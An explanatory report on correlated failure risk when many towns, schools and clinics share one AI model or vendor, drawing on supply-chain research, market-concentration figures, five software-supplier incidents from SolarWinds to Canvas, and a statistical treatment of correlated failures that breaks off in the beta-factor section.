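# Correlated failure when thousands of small institutions share one AI vendor

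## What it means for many institutions to share one AI vendor

Small public institutions, such as towns, school districts, clinics and hospitals, rarely build artificial intelligence (AI) themselves. They buy finished products, many of which run on the same few models. A fault in one model, or at one of the companies between a model and its users, can therefore reach thousands of institutions at once. Many of these are low-capacity institutions, with few or no staff to handle security or evaluate AI. Computer security specialists have debated this kind of shared exposure since at least 2003, when the concern was Microsoft Windows.

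Three institutions in one rural county might buy AI products from three different companies. A town office with a staff of three pays for an assistant that drafts council minutes and answers residents' questions about permits. A clinic uses an app that listens to appointments and writes the visit notes. The school district has a tool that gives pupils feedback on their essays. The products have different brand names and separate contracts, but all three send text to the same model and pass on its output. If an update caused the model to start dropping the word "not" from long passages, the clinic's notes could record an allergy that the patient denied having, and the town's assistant could tell a resident that a garden shed needs a permit when it doesn't. Nobody in the county would have reason to connect the two mistakes, because the products appear unrelated.

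### From the model to the resident

The chain begins with the model developer, the company that trains and updates a foundation model. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies build into many different products. Everyone further down the chain shares the model, including whatever blind spots its training left. Only the developer can retrain it. The developer also knows the most about how the model behaves in general, though it may not know that a given stream of requests comes from a clinic.

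The model runs on a cloud host's machines, typically those of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Nearly all AI deployments depend on such companies for computing, storage and networking, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who does what in AI supply chains. Customers of one host share its data centres and networks, and the host can change or shut down any of these. It can see load and traffic but ordinarily cannot judge whether an answer was right. The route from developer to host can also be less direct than the brand names suggest. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collected business ties between AI companies from some 13,000 public documents. Its examples include OpenAI serving its models through Google Cloud, a competitor's service, and the Chinese company ByteDance reaching OpenAI's models through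 a Microsoft licence.

The product vendor comes next and turns the model into something a clinic can use. ("AI vendor" covers both this company and the developer where the difference does not matter.) The vendor writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to other software and sometimes trains it further on specialised data, which is called fine-tuning. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app much like the clinic's. One organisation trains the base model and the app's developer fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals, so at least four organisations have shaped the product. All the vendor's customers share its additions, which it can change on any working day. The vendor can see these additions and, if the contract allows, the output, but it cannot easily tell where a fault came from because fine-tuning mixes the contributions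 "much like a blended soup", in the paper's words.

Many small institutions buy AI products through a reseller or a managed service provider, a firm that runs computer systems for many small clients, usually remotely. The provider's clients share its technicians, remote-access tools and standard settings. The provider can switch a product on or off for all of them in an afternoon, and it can see which clients have the product and whether it is running. It may well be the only party in the county able to notice that a town and a clinic are having trouble in the same week.

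The institution controls a few settings, chooses who uses the tool, and decides whether a person checks the output. Those choices affect everyone it serves. The institution sees only its own cases, and a resident or patient sees only a single letter or visit note and may not know that software wrote it. So the people best placed to recognise a wrong answer are at the opposite end of the chain from those who can correct its cause.

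### Why an institution may not know which model it uses

The clinic's contract is with the app's vendor and may never mention a model. Hopkins and colleagues describe the supply chain as a graph in which each participant usually knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows their suppliers, and rarely knows anything beyond that. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why information about risks also spreads poorly along the chain: companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when two suppliers' contributions are combined, so they first appear when the customer is already using the product.

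Even a vendor's honest answer to "which model do you use?" can go out of date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how a buyer on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer, changes models "by changing one string" of text. A product vendor that has built its software this way can move to a cheaper model overnight, and a town clerk using the product will see no change on the screen. The question also has no single answer when a company uses more than one model at a time. Cen and colleagues, for example, list IBM as renting OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger one.

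The standing instructions are hidden too. Each organisation along the chain can add its own but can't see anyone else's. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that if a model begins to treat one group of people worse than another, no organisation can tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination. Researchers call this limit on what each participant can see the "accountability horizon".

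Much larger organisations have the same problem. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, a group of practitioners, most of them from finance and technology companies with risk departments, described limited visibility over model design, performance changes and update schedules. They also described little control over changes that vendors make, often at short notice. Public records give outsiders little information about which companies use which vendor. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, found that only 29.2% of the reports that mention AI name a vendor. A company that leaves the name out may still know it, but nobody else can count how many companies depend on the same supplier.

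### Correlated failure and cascades

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Here "correlated failure" means failures at many institutions that occur together because they have a common cause. Reliability engineers use a similar term, common-cause failure, for one event that disables several components the designers had assumed to be independent. The faulty update in the county is such an event, because it harms both the clinic and the town, and neither one's trouble affects the other.

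In a cascade, one institution's failure causes another's. Suppose the clinic's app stops working, appointments run late, and patients drive to a hospital forty miles away, where the emergency department fills up. The hospital is affected even if it doesn't use the model or any other AI.

The distinction matters because the two call for different precautions. Keeping a second transcription app in reserve protects the clinic if the first vendor goes bankrupt. It doesn't protect against a fault in the model if both apps run on that model, and for the reasons above, the clinic may be unable to find out whether they do. Spare beds at the hospital help against the cascade whatever caused it, but they don't make anybody's visit notes more accurate.

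Correlated failures also differ in how soon anyone notices them. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members contrasted a provider outage, which can spread trouble within minutes, with errors that build up gradually across many firms. Errors of the second kind, such as a missing "not", may become apparent only when someone compares one firm with another.

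### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants a single crop can lose all of it to one blight. A software monoculture, a group of organisations running the same software, carries a similar risk because its members share the software's flaws. The best-known statement of this danger is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper by seven security specialists about Microsoft, whose Windows then made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States.

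Geer and colleagues start from the observation that nearly all networked computers had the same weaknesses, so someone writing a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, did not have to guess much about its targets. Two then-recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, had spread quickly for that reason. Geer and colleagues call this "cascade failure", and the term fits because each infected machine attacks others. But a worm can spread only to machines that share the flaw it exploits, so the failure also has a common cause.

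They distinguished two ways of preparing for failure. Redundancy, which means keeping spares, protects well against random faults but does little against an attack that can reach every machine, because the spares have the same vulnerability. Only diversity, which means using more than one kind of system, protects against such an attack. They proposed that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They also saw that the risk was growing fastest at the edges of the network, among ordinary users who were not security experts and did not want to be. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months. A three-person town office in 2026 is in much the same position as those users.

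The paper's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group that had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case, although it said the paper's conclusions were reached independently. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, an analyst named Gartenberg objected that any popular system draws attackers and that interconnection is the weak link: "Monoculture has nothing to do with it." He recalled that Apple's Macintosh had plenty of viruses when its market share was larger. This is a fair reason to doubt that attackers would ignore a second system. It does not address the claim that an attack on one system would spare users of the other, and it has little bearing on AI failures that involve no attacker, such as a bad update.

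Geer lost his job as a consulting firm's chief technology officer after the paper came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years after the paper, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code so that one attack would not work equally well on every copy. That was diversity within a single product, without a second supplier. Customers of an online AI model have less of even this variety, because they send requests to a common service instead of running separate copies on their own machines.

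### Why small buyers end up with the same supplier

Price is the first reason institutions end up sharing a model. Training a foundation model costs far more than any town or small software company could pay, and Hopkins and colleagues attribute the rapid spread of AI after 2022 largely to general-purpose models that spared businesses this expense. Using one has also become cheap. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calculated in a 2026 policy brief that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Product vendors facing the same prices and quality rankings tend to pick from the same short list, so the county's three institutions could choose three different vendors and still end up using the same model.

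Joint purchasing also leads small institutions to the same vendors. A small office cannot spare staff for the legal and technical work of writing a software tender, so public bodies often order from a contract that a state agency, a regional education service or a buying group has already negotiated. The terms are usually better than a single town could get, but there are fewer approved products to choose from, and neighbouring towns are ordering from the same list.

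Existing software also influences which vendor an institution chooses. An AI tool that reads and writes to the existing student database or patient records saves hours of copying, and the company that sold the database is often best able to offer one. Many hospitals get their AI from their records-system vendor. Geer and colleagues described how close integration between Windows and Microsoft Office made it hard for customers to leave, because people had to use Office if everyone else could use only that. The OECD lists the same forces in today's market for AI applications, including bundling with existing products, default settings and the cost of switching.

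Choosing the same AI vendor as many others can be sensible for each institution, but the price each one pays does not reflect the added risk that they all fail together.

### How concentrated the market is

Reliable figures are scarce, and those that exist measure different things. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Only eight of them offered the best quality available at a given price, and a developer usually kept that position for a few months. In its brief, the OECD calls the market both "highly oligopolistic" and contested.

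Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. For the sale of language-model services, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to roughly two equal firms and then roughly five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, but the four largest firms together still held 81%. The paper classes the 2026 market as "moderately concentrated", but its score is above 1,800, the threshold for "highly concentrated" in the 2023 American merger guidelines.

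Usage on OpenRouter is more scattered, with the largest supplier at 19% and the index near 1,150, or about nine equal firms, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. These figures are a poor guide for a school district, because half of the usage that OpenRouter classifies is programming and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also finds that, among open models, which anyone may download and run, developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than 50% of the market. An institution without technical staff can benefit from this wider choice only if its product vendor takes advantage of it.

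Cen and colleagues find concentration rising instead. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 80% of all ties in their data and about 85% of ties that concern models. They count relationships reported in news stories and press releases, not sales, and their search began from 36 large model providers, which biases the result towards well-known companies. The two trends are compatible, because a developer can lose market share while signing up more partners. The number of partners may matter more than market share for how far a fault spreads.

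Finance has the best surveys of actual users. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many use several, so these figures are not market shares. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three companies made up 44% of the model providers firms reported and 73% of the cloud providers. Cloud hosting narrows the choice further, because a vendor that changes models may stay with the same host. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the three largest hosts have 63% of their market.

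None of these figures covers towns, schools or clinics, but even the lowest, OpenRouter's, would leave a large exposure. The United States has about 13,000 school districts. If each relied on one model, and they split among suppliers as OpenRouter's customers do, the largest supplier would serve nearly 2,500 of them.

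## How five software suppliers' failures reached thousands of customers

Suppliers of ordinary software have already failed on this scale several times. Five cases between 2020 and 2026 cover the main ways a fault at one company can reach a school or a town hall. Some failures harmed nearly every customer they could reach, while others harmed fewer than one in a hundred. The share harmed depended mostly on whether an attacker had to attack each victim separately and on who ran the affected machines.

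### SolarWinds: a tampered update with a valid signature

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their own networks. In September 2019 intruders got into the systems SolarWinds used to build Orion from its source code. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruders added a backdoor to the program during the build, before SolarWinds attached its digital signature. A signature lets a customer's computer confirm who made a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, so the altered updates passed the check with a genuine signature. SolarWinds issued these updates between March and June 2020, and customers who followed standard security advice by installing them promptly were less safe than those who neglected to update.

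The hidden code stayed inactive on each machine for about two weeks. It then reported which organisation it was in, and the attackers decided whether to go further. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and GAO says the attackers went on to exploit a smaller set of high-value targets. The White House put that group at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, while SolarWinds later put it at fewer than 100 customers. On either count, the attackers exploited well under 1% of the customers that received the update.

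The attackers were spies, who had to work through each network by hand and had little to gain from a county water department. No technical barrier protected the other customers, so a ransomware gang could have used the same access to lock files at thousands of them.

The tampered updates circulated for about eight months before anyone linked them to an intrusion. In November 2020, FireEye, a security company that used Orion itself, noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. Its investigators traced the intrusion to their Orion server, took the software apart and found the added code. Few customers could have done that. Even federal agencies were poorly prepared. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites an earlier review which found that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for supply-chain risk.

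A small customer could not have inspected Orion's code, but it could have cut the hidden code off from its instructions by blocking the Orion server from contacting the open internet. Doing that requires knowing which connections the server needs, and a town without technical staff can only ask its supplier.

### Kaseya: ransomware through the managed service provider

Kaseya's VSA lets managed service providers install software and change settings on their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, the Friday before an American holiday weekend, a criminal group called REvil used flaws in VSA to take control of providers' servers. It then used those servers to install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, on the clients' computers. TechTarget reported that Kaseya found no sign that anyone had altered its code. The attackers spread the ransomware through VSA's normal function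 of sending software to many computers at once.

Leonardtown, Maryland, has about 2,900 residents. Shortly after 12:30 that Friday, a warning appeared on the town administrator's screen and the computer froze. *Global ransomware attack takes a Maryland town offline* (Lerman and Velazco, 2021) reports that the attack locked 17 of the town's 19 computers. One of the other two had been switched off while its user was on holiday. The attackers wanted $45,000 per computer, which the town never seriously considered paying. Its staff helped residents in person and by phone, went home to print documents, and sent the quarterly utility bills out late. StateScoop's *Maryland towns impacted in Kaseya ransomware breach* adds that neither Leonardtown nor nearby North Beach, another victim, had IT staff or dealt directly with Kaseya. Leonardtown had a contract with a local provider, JustTech, which had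 chosen Kaseya's tool.

JustTech had backups and a recovery plan, but the plan had not allowed for a common-cause failure. The firm's owner told Lerman and Velazco that it "never envisioned we would need to do everyone at once". The technicians who should have helped Leonardtown were busy restoring systems for JustTech's other affected clients in five states.

According to *Kaseya VSA Disclosure* (Oudshoorn, 2021), the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that looks for security holes and reports them privately, warned Kaseya about the flaws on 6 April, nearly three months before the attack. Kaseya fixed several of them in April and May, and on 26 June it fixed the remaining two in the version of VSA that it hosted itself. Providers who ran VSA on their own servers did not yet have that fix when the attack came six days later. They had to wait until 11 July, according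 to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In this case, the customers of the hosted version, who had given the vendor the most control, were better protected, and Kaseya said there was no evidence that the attack had compromised any of them.

The attack harmed a small fraction of the businesses it could have reached. It entered through about 60 of Kaseya's direct customers, most of them service providers, and spread to between 800 and 1,500 of their clients. That was less than 0.2% of the 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses that Kaseya's customers managed, according to figures in CBS News' *Up to 1,500 businesses compromised by latest ransomware attack, Kaseya CEO says*. Kaseya credited its own quick response, but others also helped. *Kaseya Case Update 2* (Gevers, 2021) reports that the number of VSA servers reachable from the internet fell from over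 2,200 to under 140 in 48 hours, after the Dutch group and its partners had urged owners to switch them off. The warning came in time for most of those servers. In New Zealand, more than 100 kindergartens went back to pen and paper, according to RNZ's *Kaseya ransomware attack hits New Zealand kindergartens* (2021). Nine schools there reported some effect, though only two had the ransomware itself, the NZ Herald reported.

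The attack took no special skill to notice, and the clients saw it first. Kaseya (2021) dates its first alert to about 2 p.m., some ninety minutes after the computers in Leonardtown had stopped. JustTech told its clients that it had found the breach and shut down the affected servers within eight minutes, but that was too late to save 17 of Leonardtown's computers.

CISA advised small clients of managed service providers to take steps that included monitoring the provider's connections and checking what its accounts were doing. That is sound advice for an organisation with staff to follow it, but in a town like Leonardtown the provider is the IT department. Using several suppliers for different jobs was a more practical defence for North Beach, because only one of them failed. Its staff kept much of their work in online programs and file storage that the ransomware did not touch. The town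 paid nothing, and according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2021) staff carried on with daily tasks until their computers came back on 12 July.

A US court later sentenced a Ukrainian affiliate of REvil to 13 years and seven months in prison for taking part in more than 2,500 ransomware attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*.

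### MOVEit: one flaw in many separate copies

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer, made by Progress Software, to send large or confidential files such as payroll records and patient lists. In 2023 most customers ran their own copies on their own servers, so there was no central machine for an attacker to capture. But all the copies had the same flaw, and a criminal group called Clop had worked out how to exploit it automatically. On 27 May, over another American holiday weekend, Clop began taking files from every vulnerable server it could find. Running separate copies did not protect customers from a flaw they all shared, as Geer and colleagues had warned twenty years earlier.

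A customer called Progress's support line on the evening of 28 May to report odd activity, and Progress issued a patch on 31 May. That was fast compared with SolarWinds, but Clop had already stolen data from many servers. The security firm Kroll later found signs that the group had been testing its method since July 2021. Clop did not lock any files, so systems kept working, and many victims learned of the theft weeks or months later from a contractor's letter.

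Scans found about 2,500 MOVEit servers reachable from the internet. Emsisoft, a security company that kept a tally from breach notices and Clop's website, eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people. There were more affected organisations than servers because a single server often held the files of many other organisations.

The National Student Clearinghouse, which confirms American students' enrolment and degrees, used MOVEit, and nearly 900 colleges had data in the stolen files. Welltok, which sent messages to patients for hospitals and insurers, exposed data on some eight million people. Some data passed through more than one company. The pension provider TIAA, which serves many college employees, sent records to PBI Research Services, which checks whether pensioners have died, and PBI used MOVEit. A college whose employees' data was stolen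 this way had bought nothing from Progress or PBI and had probably never heard of either.

The colleges and hospitals at the end of such a chain could not have installed the patch, because they did not run the server. They could only have limited what the contractor held, by sending fewer details and insisting that it delete files after use. Files need to stay on a transfer server only until the recipient has collected them, so deleting them would also have helped organisations that ran MOVEit themselves, since the theft came before the patch. New York City's school department, which had its own server, lost about 19,000 documents with data on some 45,000 students.

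### CrowdStrike: a faulty update with no attacker

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows so that it can stop an attack early. The company updates Falcon by sending small files of detection rules, often several times a day. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a file with a rule that checked a twenty-first piece of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only twenty. Falcon looked for the missing item in memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. When the machine restarted, Falcon loaded the same file and Windows crashed again.

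CrowdStrike's own analysis found that an automatic checker had approved the file because of a bug. Earlier rules of the same type had accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the mismatch had caused no problems in months of tests and live use. CrowdStrike released new versions of the main program gradually, but it treated rule files as routine data and sent them to everyone at once.

Customers noticed within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. The CrowdStrike customers' machines that were unaffected were mostly switched off, offline or running a different operating system. Because no attacker was choosing targets, the fault harmed almost every customer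 it could reach.

Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. Someone usually had to go to each one, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. A large company could send hundreds of technicians to its offices, but a small clinic's wait depended on how soon its IT provider could visit, as Leonardtown's had. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Tully and colleagues looked for hospital services that had gone offline that day and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed which of these hospitals ran its software. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many hospitals were disrupted than of how much of the disruption CrowdStrike caused.

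Falcon already had a setting that kept a customer one or two versions behind, so that others would encounter any new bugs first. The setting applied to the main program but not to rule files, so customers who chose it could have believed they were protected from bad updates and still had their computers crash along with everyone else's.

Afterwards CrowdStrike added a check on the number of items and expanded its testing. It also began releasing rule files in stages, first to its own machines and then to growing groups of customers, and gave customers some control over when they receive them. From 2025 Microsoft required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually too. These changes were inexpensive, since CrowdStrike already knew how to release software in stages and had exempted rule files because speed seemed to matter more.

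### Canvas: a hosted platform entered through its free accounts

Canvas is an online platform where teachers set assignments, collect work and record grades. Its owner, Instructure, runs it as a hosted service for about 30 million active users at more than 8,000 institutions. Intruders first got in on 25 April 2026. Instructure says in its *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) that it detected them on 29 April and revoked their access, but that they had already taken data. It disclosed the breach publicly on 1 May.

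The attackers had entered through Free-For-Teacher, a free version of Canvas. Bloomberg Government's *KKR, Instructure Sued After Canvas EdTech Tool Data Breach* (2026) describes it as a demonstration programme for educators whose schools were not Canvas customers. A flaw in it gave access to the data of paying schools. Those schools could not close the free accounts, and most had no reason to know that the free version was connected to their records.

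By 6 May, Instructure was telling customers that it believed it had contained the incident and that Canvas was fully operational, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). The next day, during final exams at many colleges, some institutions' login pages displayed a ransom note from ShinyHunters, the criminal group behind the theft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026) puts the number of affected customers at about 300, and Maundrill's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector* (2026) puts it at about 330. Instructure says that it detected and stopped the second intrusion in about ten minutes and that the group took no further data. But at the time it could not be sure how far the intruders had got, so it took Canvas offline for everyone and displayed a message describing the shutdown as scheduled maintenance.

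The theft, the defacement and the shutdown each affected a different number of institutions. The ransom note appeared at a few hundred. The shutdown affected every customer, including any school from which the group had stolen nothing.

The size of the theft is harder to establish. ShinyHunters claimed to have data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions. Many later accounts, including the Institute for Security and Technology's, state a precise figure of 8,809 institutions as fact. That figure came from the hackers, and the institute reports that nobody knew how accurate their list was. The claim of 275 million is about nine times the number of active users, so if it is true, it must include many former users or count people more than once. Instructure confirmed that the group took usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages, and an earlier statement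 also mentioned student ID numbers. It said it had found no evidence that the theft included passwords, dates of birth, government identifiers or financial information. It did not confirm either of the hackers' totals. Partial counts from other bodies show that the breach was very large. The Utah Privacy Commission's *Educational Data Collection & Breaches* (2026) counts nearly a million affected students in that state alone, and a British review found about 160 affected universities and colleges.

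Institutions depended on Instructure to tell them what had happened. The University of Oxford (2026) learned on 6 May that the theft included its users' data, a week after Instructure had found the intruders. Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) page shows how little a customer could add to Instructure's account. The university first told its students that Canvas was safe to use and that, according to Instructure, the company had quickly removed the attacker. In late July it reported that the attacker had taken messages between its users but not its basic user records. Instructure was still analysing the messages and hoped to deliver the details in late September, five months after the theft.

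The Krebs article also includes a claim by Dipan Mann, who runs a security company, that there had been an earlier warning. Mann argued that ShinyHunters had breached Instructure at least three times in eight months, starting with a theft of files from the University of Pennsylvania in September 2025 that partly involved access through Canvas. In Mann's view, Instructure and the press treated that theft as one university's problem. Mann has an interest in selling security, and a link between the incidents does not prove that Instructure could have foreseen the later ones. But he describes a real difficulty with correlated failures, because the first victim of a shared weakness looks like an isolated case.

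#### Disconnecting and reconnecting

Schools could not have prevented the breach, but they had to decide whether to keep using Canvas. Instructure had the service running again by 8 or 9 May. Oxford cut off access as a precaution at midday on 8 May and restored it at noon on 11 May, after investigating the incident itself and receiving further assurances from the company. Many American districts had nobody who could investigate. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, who brought state officials together during the incident, recalled that smaller institutions, unlike larger ones, often could not assess the risk themselves. Some states could switch Canvas off statewide with one decision, while others had to contact districts one by one to find out who was using it.

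The *Technology Security Alert* (2026) from Federal Student Aid, an office of the US Department of Education, advised institutions to replace the keys that connected Canvas to their other systems, require a second login check on all accounts, and remove free or unused accounts. This advice was useful for limiting further damage, but it would not have kept ShinyHunters out, because only Instructure could close the entry point the group used.

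Colleges that had bought Canvas through the university technology consortium Internet2 did somewhat better. They could question Instructure's managers at a meeting with more than 235 participants, read a non-public interim summary of the forensic findings, and rely on contract rights the consortium had negotiated. None of this stopped the theft, but it gave small colleges information they could hardly have obtained alone. Leaving Canvas was rarely practical. *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack* (Mangrum, 2026) reports experts' view that local school systems probably could not build their own platform, and by August schools in Virginia were using Canvas again.

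#### Ransom, losses and lawsuits

On 11 May Instructure apologised and announced an "agreement" with the attackers, who it said had returned the data and supplied evidence of destroying their copies. Computer Weekly's *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) both state that the company paid a ransom. Instructure does not mention a payment in its fact sheet, where it concedes that there is never complete certainty in dealing with criminals. An earlier breach at PowerSchool, which sells student records software, gives reason to doubt that the attackers destroyed their copies. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Digital Download*, an intruder who had gained access to a maintenance account in December 2024 reportedly took data on 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers, from both schools that ran the software themselves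 and schools that used the hosted version. PowerSchool paid for the data's deletion, but some months later individual school districts began receiving extortion demands based on it.

The Canvas outage appears to have caused modest financial losses, at least in Britain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades cyber events by cost, estimated the British loss at below £10 million, its threshold for a formal assessment, Computer Weekly reports. Most of the cost came from responding to the breach and little from lost teaching, because universities could still teach in person and accept work by other means. The estimate is a poor guide to losses from an outage at a service with no such fallback. When a ransomware attack in February 2024 shut down Change Healthcare, which passed insurance claims between much of the American health system and its insurers, pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions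 and many practices went unpaid for weeks. The attackers also took data on about 190 million people, the largest known breach of American health records.

The Department of Education's privacy office wrote to Instructure on 12 May to request audit reports, security test results and other documents. A committee of the House of Representatives asked for a briefing. In June a federal judge in Utah merged 33 lawsuits over the breach into one case, according to *Utah Federal Judge Consolidates 33 Education Data Breach Complaints* (Mealey's, 2026). The court was still appointing lawyers to lead the case's three tracks in late August, when Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith announced its own appointment in *CSKD Partner Beena McDonald Appointed to Plaintiffs' Executive Committee*. By October a breach at another shared supplier had exposed the data of millions of Californian students. *Hackers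 Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) identifies the supplier as ETS, which manages testing services for the state's public schools.

### Which routes an AI service shares

Like Canvas, most AI products that small institutions buy are hosted services, which the vendor runs and updates itself. They share the same risks, since a weak point in one product can expose other customers' data, and the vendor may have to shut everyone out while it investigates. The vendor can also change a model or its instructions for all customers at once, so a bad update could spread much as CrowdStrike's did. Reversing a bad update is easier on a hosted service, because nobody has to visit each customer's machines. But a model that has become slightly less accurate keeps answering, which makes the problem harder to notice than a crash, and withdrawing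 the update does not correct the visit notes the model has already written.

An attacker who tampered with a hosted service from inside the vendor would not need to get a forged update past any customer's checks. Customers would also have less to examine. FireEye found the hidden code in Orion because it had a copy of the program on its own server, but a clinic that uses a vendor's hosted model has no copy to inspect.

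Whether an AI product could spread harm the way Kaseya's VSA did depends on what the product is allowed to do. An assistant that only drafts text for a clerk to read cannot install anything. But an AI agent that is allowed to edit records, send email or change settings has the kind of authority that made VSA dangerous, and so does anyone who controls the agent. MOVEit's flaw was present in thousands of separate copies. That problem mostly disappears with a hosted AI service, because the vendor can repair it once for everybody, as Kaseya did with its hosted version. Harm can still spread through contractors, as it did with MOVEit. A school that has refused to buy any AI product may still have its pupils' data in one if the company that handles its testing or transport uses it.

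| Case | How the failure travelled | Exposed and harmed | How long unseen, and who noticed | Does the route carry over to a hosted AI service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered update with the supplier's genuine signature | Nearly 18,000 customers received it; the attackers exploited about 100 | About eight months; a customer that was itself a security company | Yes, in altered form: customers install nothing and have no copy to inspect |
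| Kaseya, 2021 | Remote-management tool, through service providers to their clients | Up to 1,000,000 managed businesses; 800 to 1,500 harmed | Minutes; clients whose screens froze | Only if the AI product can act on the customer's systems |
| MOVEit, 2023 | One flaw in many separate copies, then through contractors | About 2,500 reachable servers; more than 2,700 organisations harmed | One to two days; a customer | Separate copies: mostly no. Contractors: yes |
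| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update sent to all customers at once | 8.5 million machines, nearly all those that received the file | Minutes; customers everywhere | Yes: easier to reverse, but harder to notice if the service keeps running |
| Canvas, 2026 | Free accounts on a shared hosted platform | All customers lost the service; number with stolen data unconfirmed | Four days for the theft, about ten minutes for the defacement; the vendor says it detected both | Yes, fully |

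## How a shared vendor changes the odds of a mass failure

If 1,000 institutions each have a 1% chance in any year that their AI product fails badly, an average of ten will fail per year, whether they use 1,000 unrelated products or all use the same one. With unrelated products, almost every year has between 4 and 17 failures. With a single product that works either for everyone or for no one, 99 years in 100 have no failures and the other year has 1,000.

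A town choosing a product faces the same 1% risk in both cases. The difference matters to anyone responsible for many institutions at once, such as a state agency, an insurer or a repair firm with a fixed number of technicians.

### How correlation widens the range

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year departs from the average. It is the square root of the variance, and for institutions that all have the same chance of failure, the variance of the yearly number of failures is

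Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of institutions, and p is each one's chance of failing in a year. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two institutions. It is 0 if knowing whether one failed doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if the two always fail together. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent failures. The bracket multiplies that variance, adding ρ for each of the N − 1 other institutions that a given institution could fail alongside.

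For the 1,000 institutions, the part before the bracket is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | If one institution fails, the chance that a given other one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | about 3 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 11% |
| 1 (all fail together) | 10 | about 100 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two towns, but it more than triples the standard deviation because the formula multiplies the correlation by 999.

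If some pairs of institutions are more closely linked than others, ρ is the average over all pairs. If a vendor's failure always hits all its customers and different vendors fail independently, ρ is roughly the chance that two institutions picked at random share a vendor. That chance is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration divided by 10,000. The 2026 index of 2,086 for language-model services would mean a ρ of about 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 45. The lower index for OpenRouter, 1,150, would still give a standard deviation of about 34. Real values would be lower if most faults reached only some of a vendor's customers, and higher if different vendors' models tend to make the same mistakes.

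### The beta-factor model

The standard deviation does not show how bad the worst year could be. Reliability engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model, which nuclear safety specialists developed in the 1970s to judge backup equipment. It divides each unit's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) of it, βp, is the chance that a common cause disables every unit at once. The rest, (1 − β)p, is the chance that the unit fails from a cause that affects it alone.

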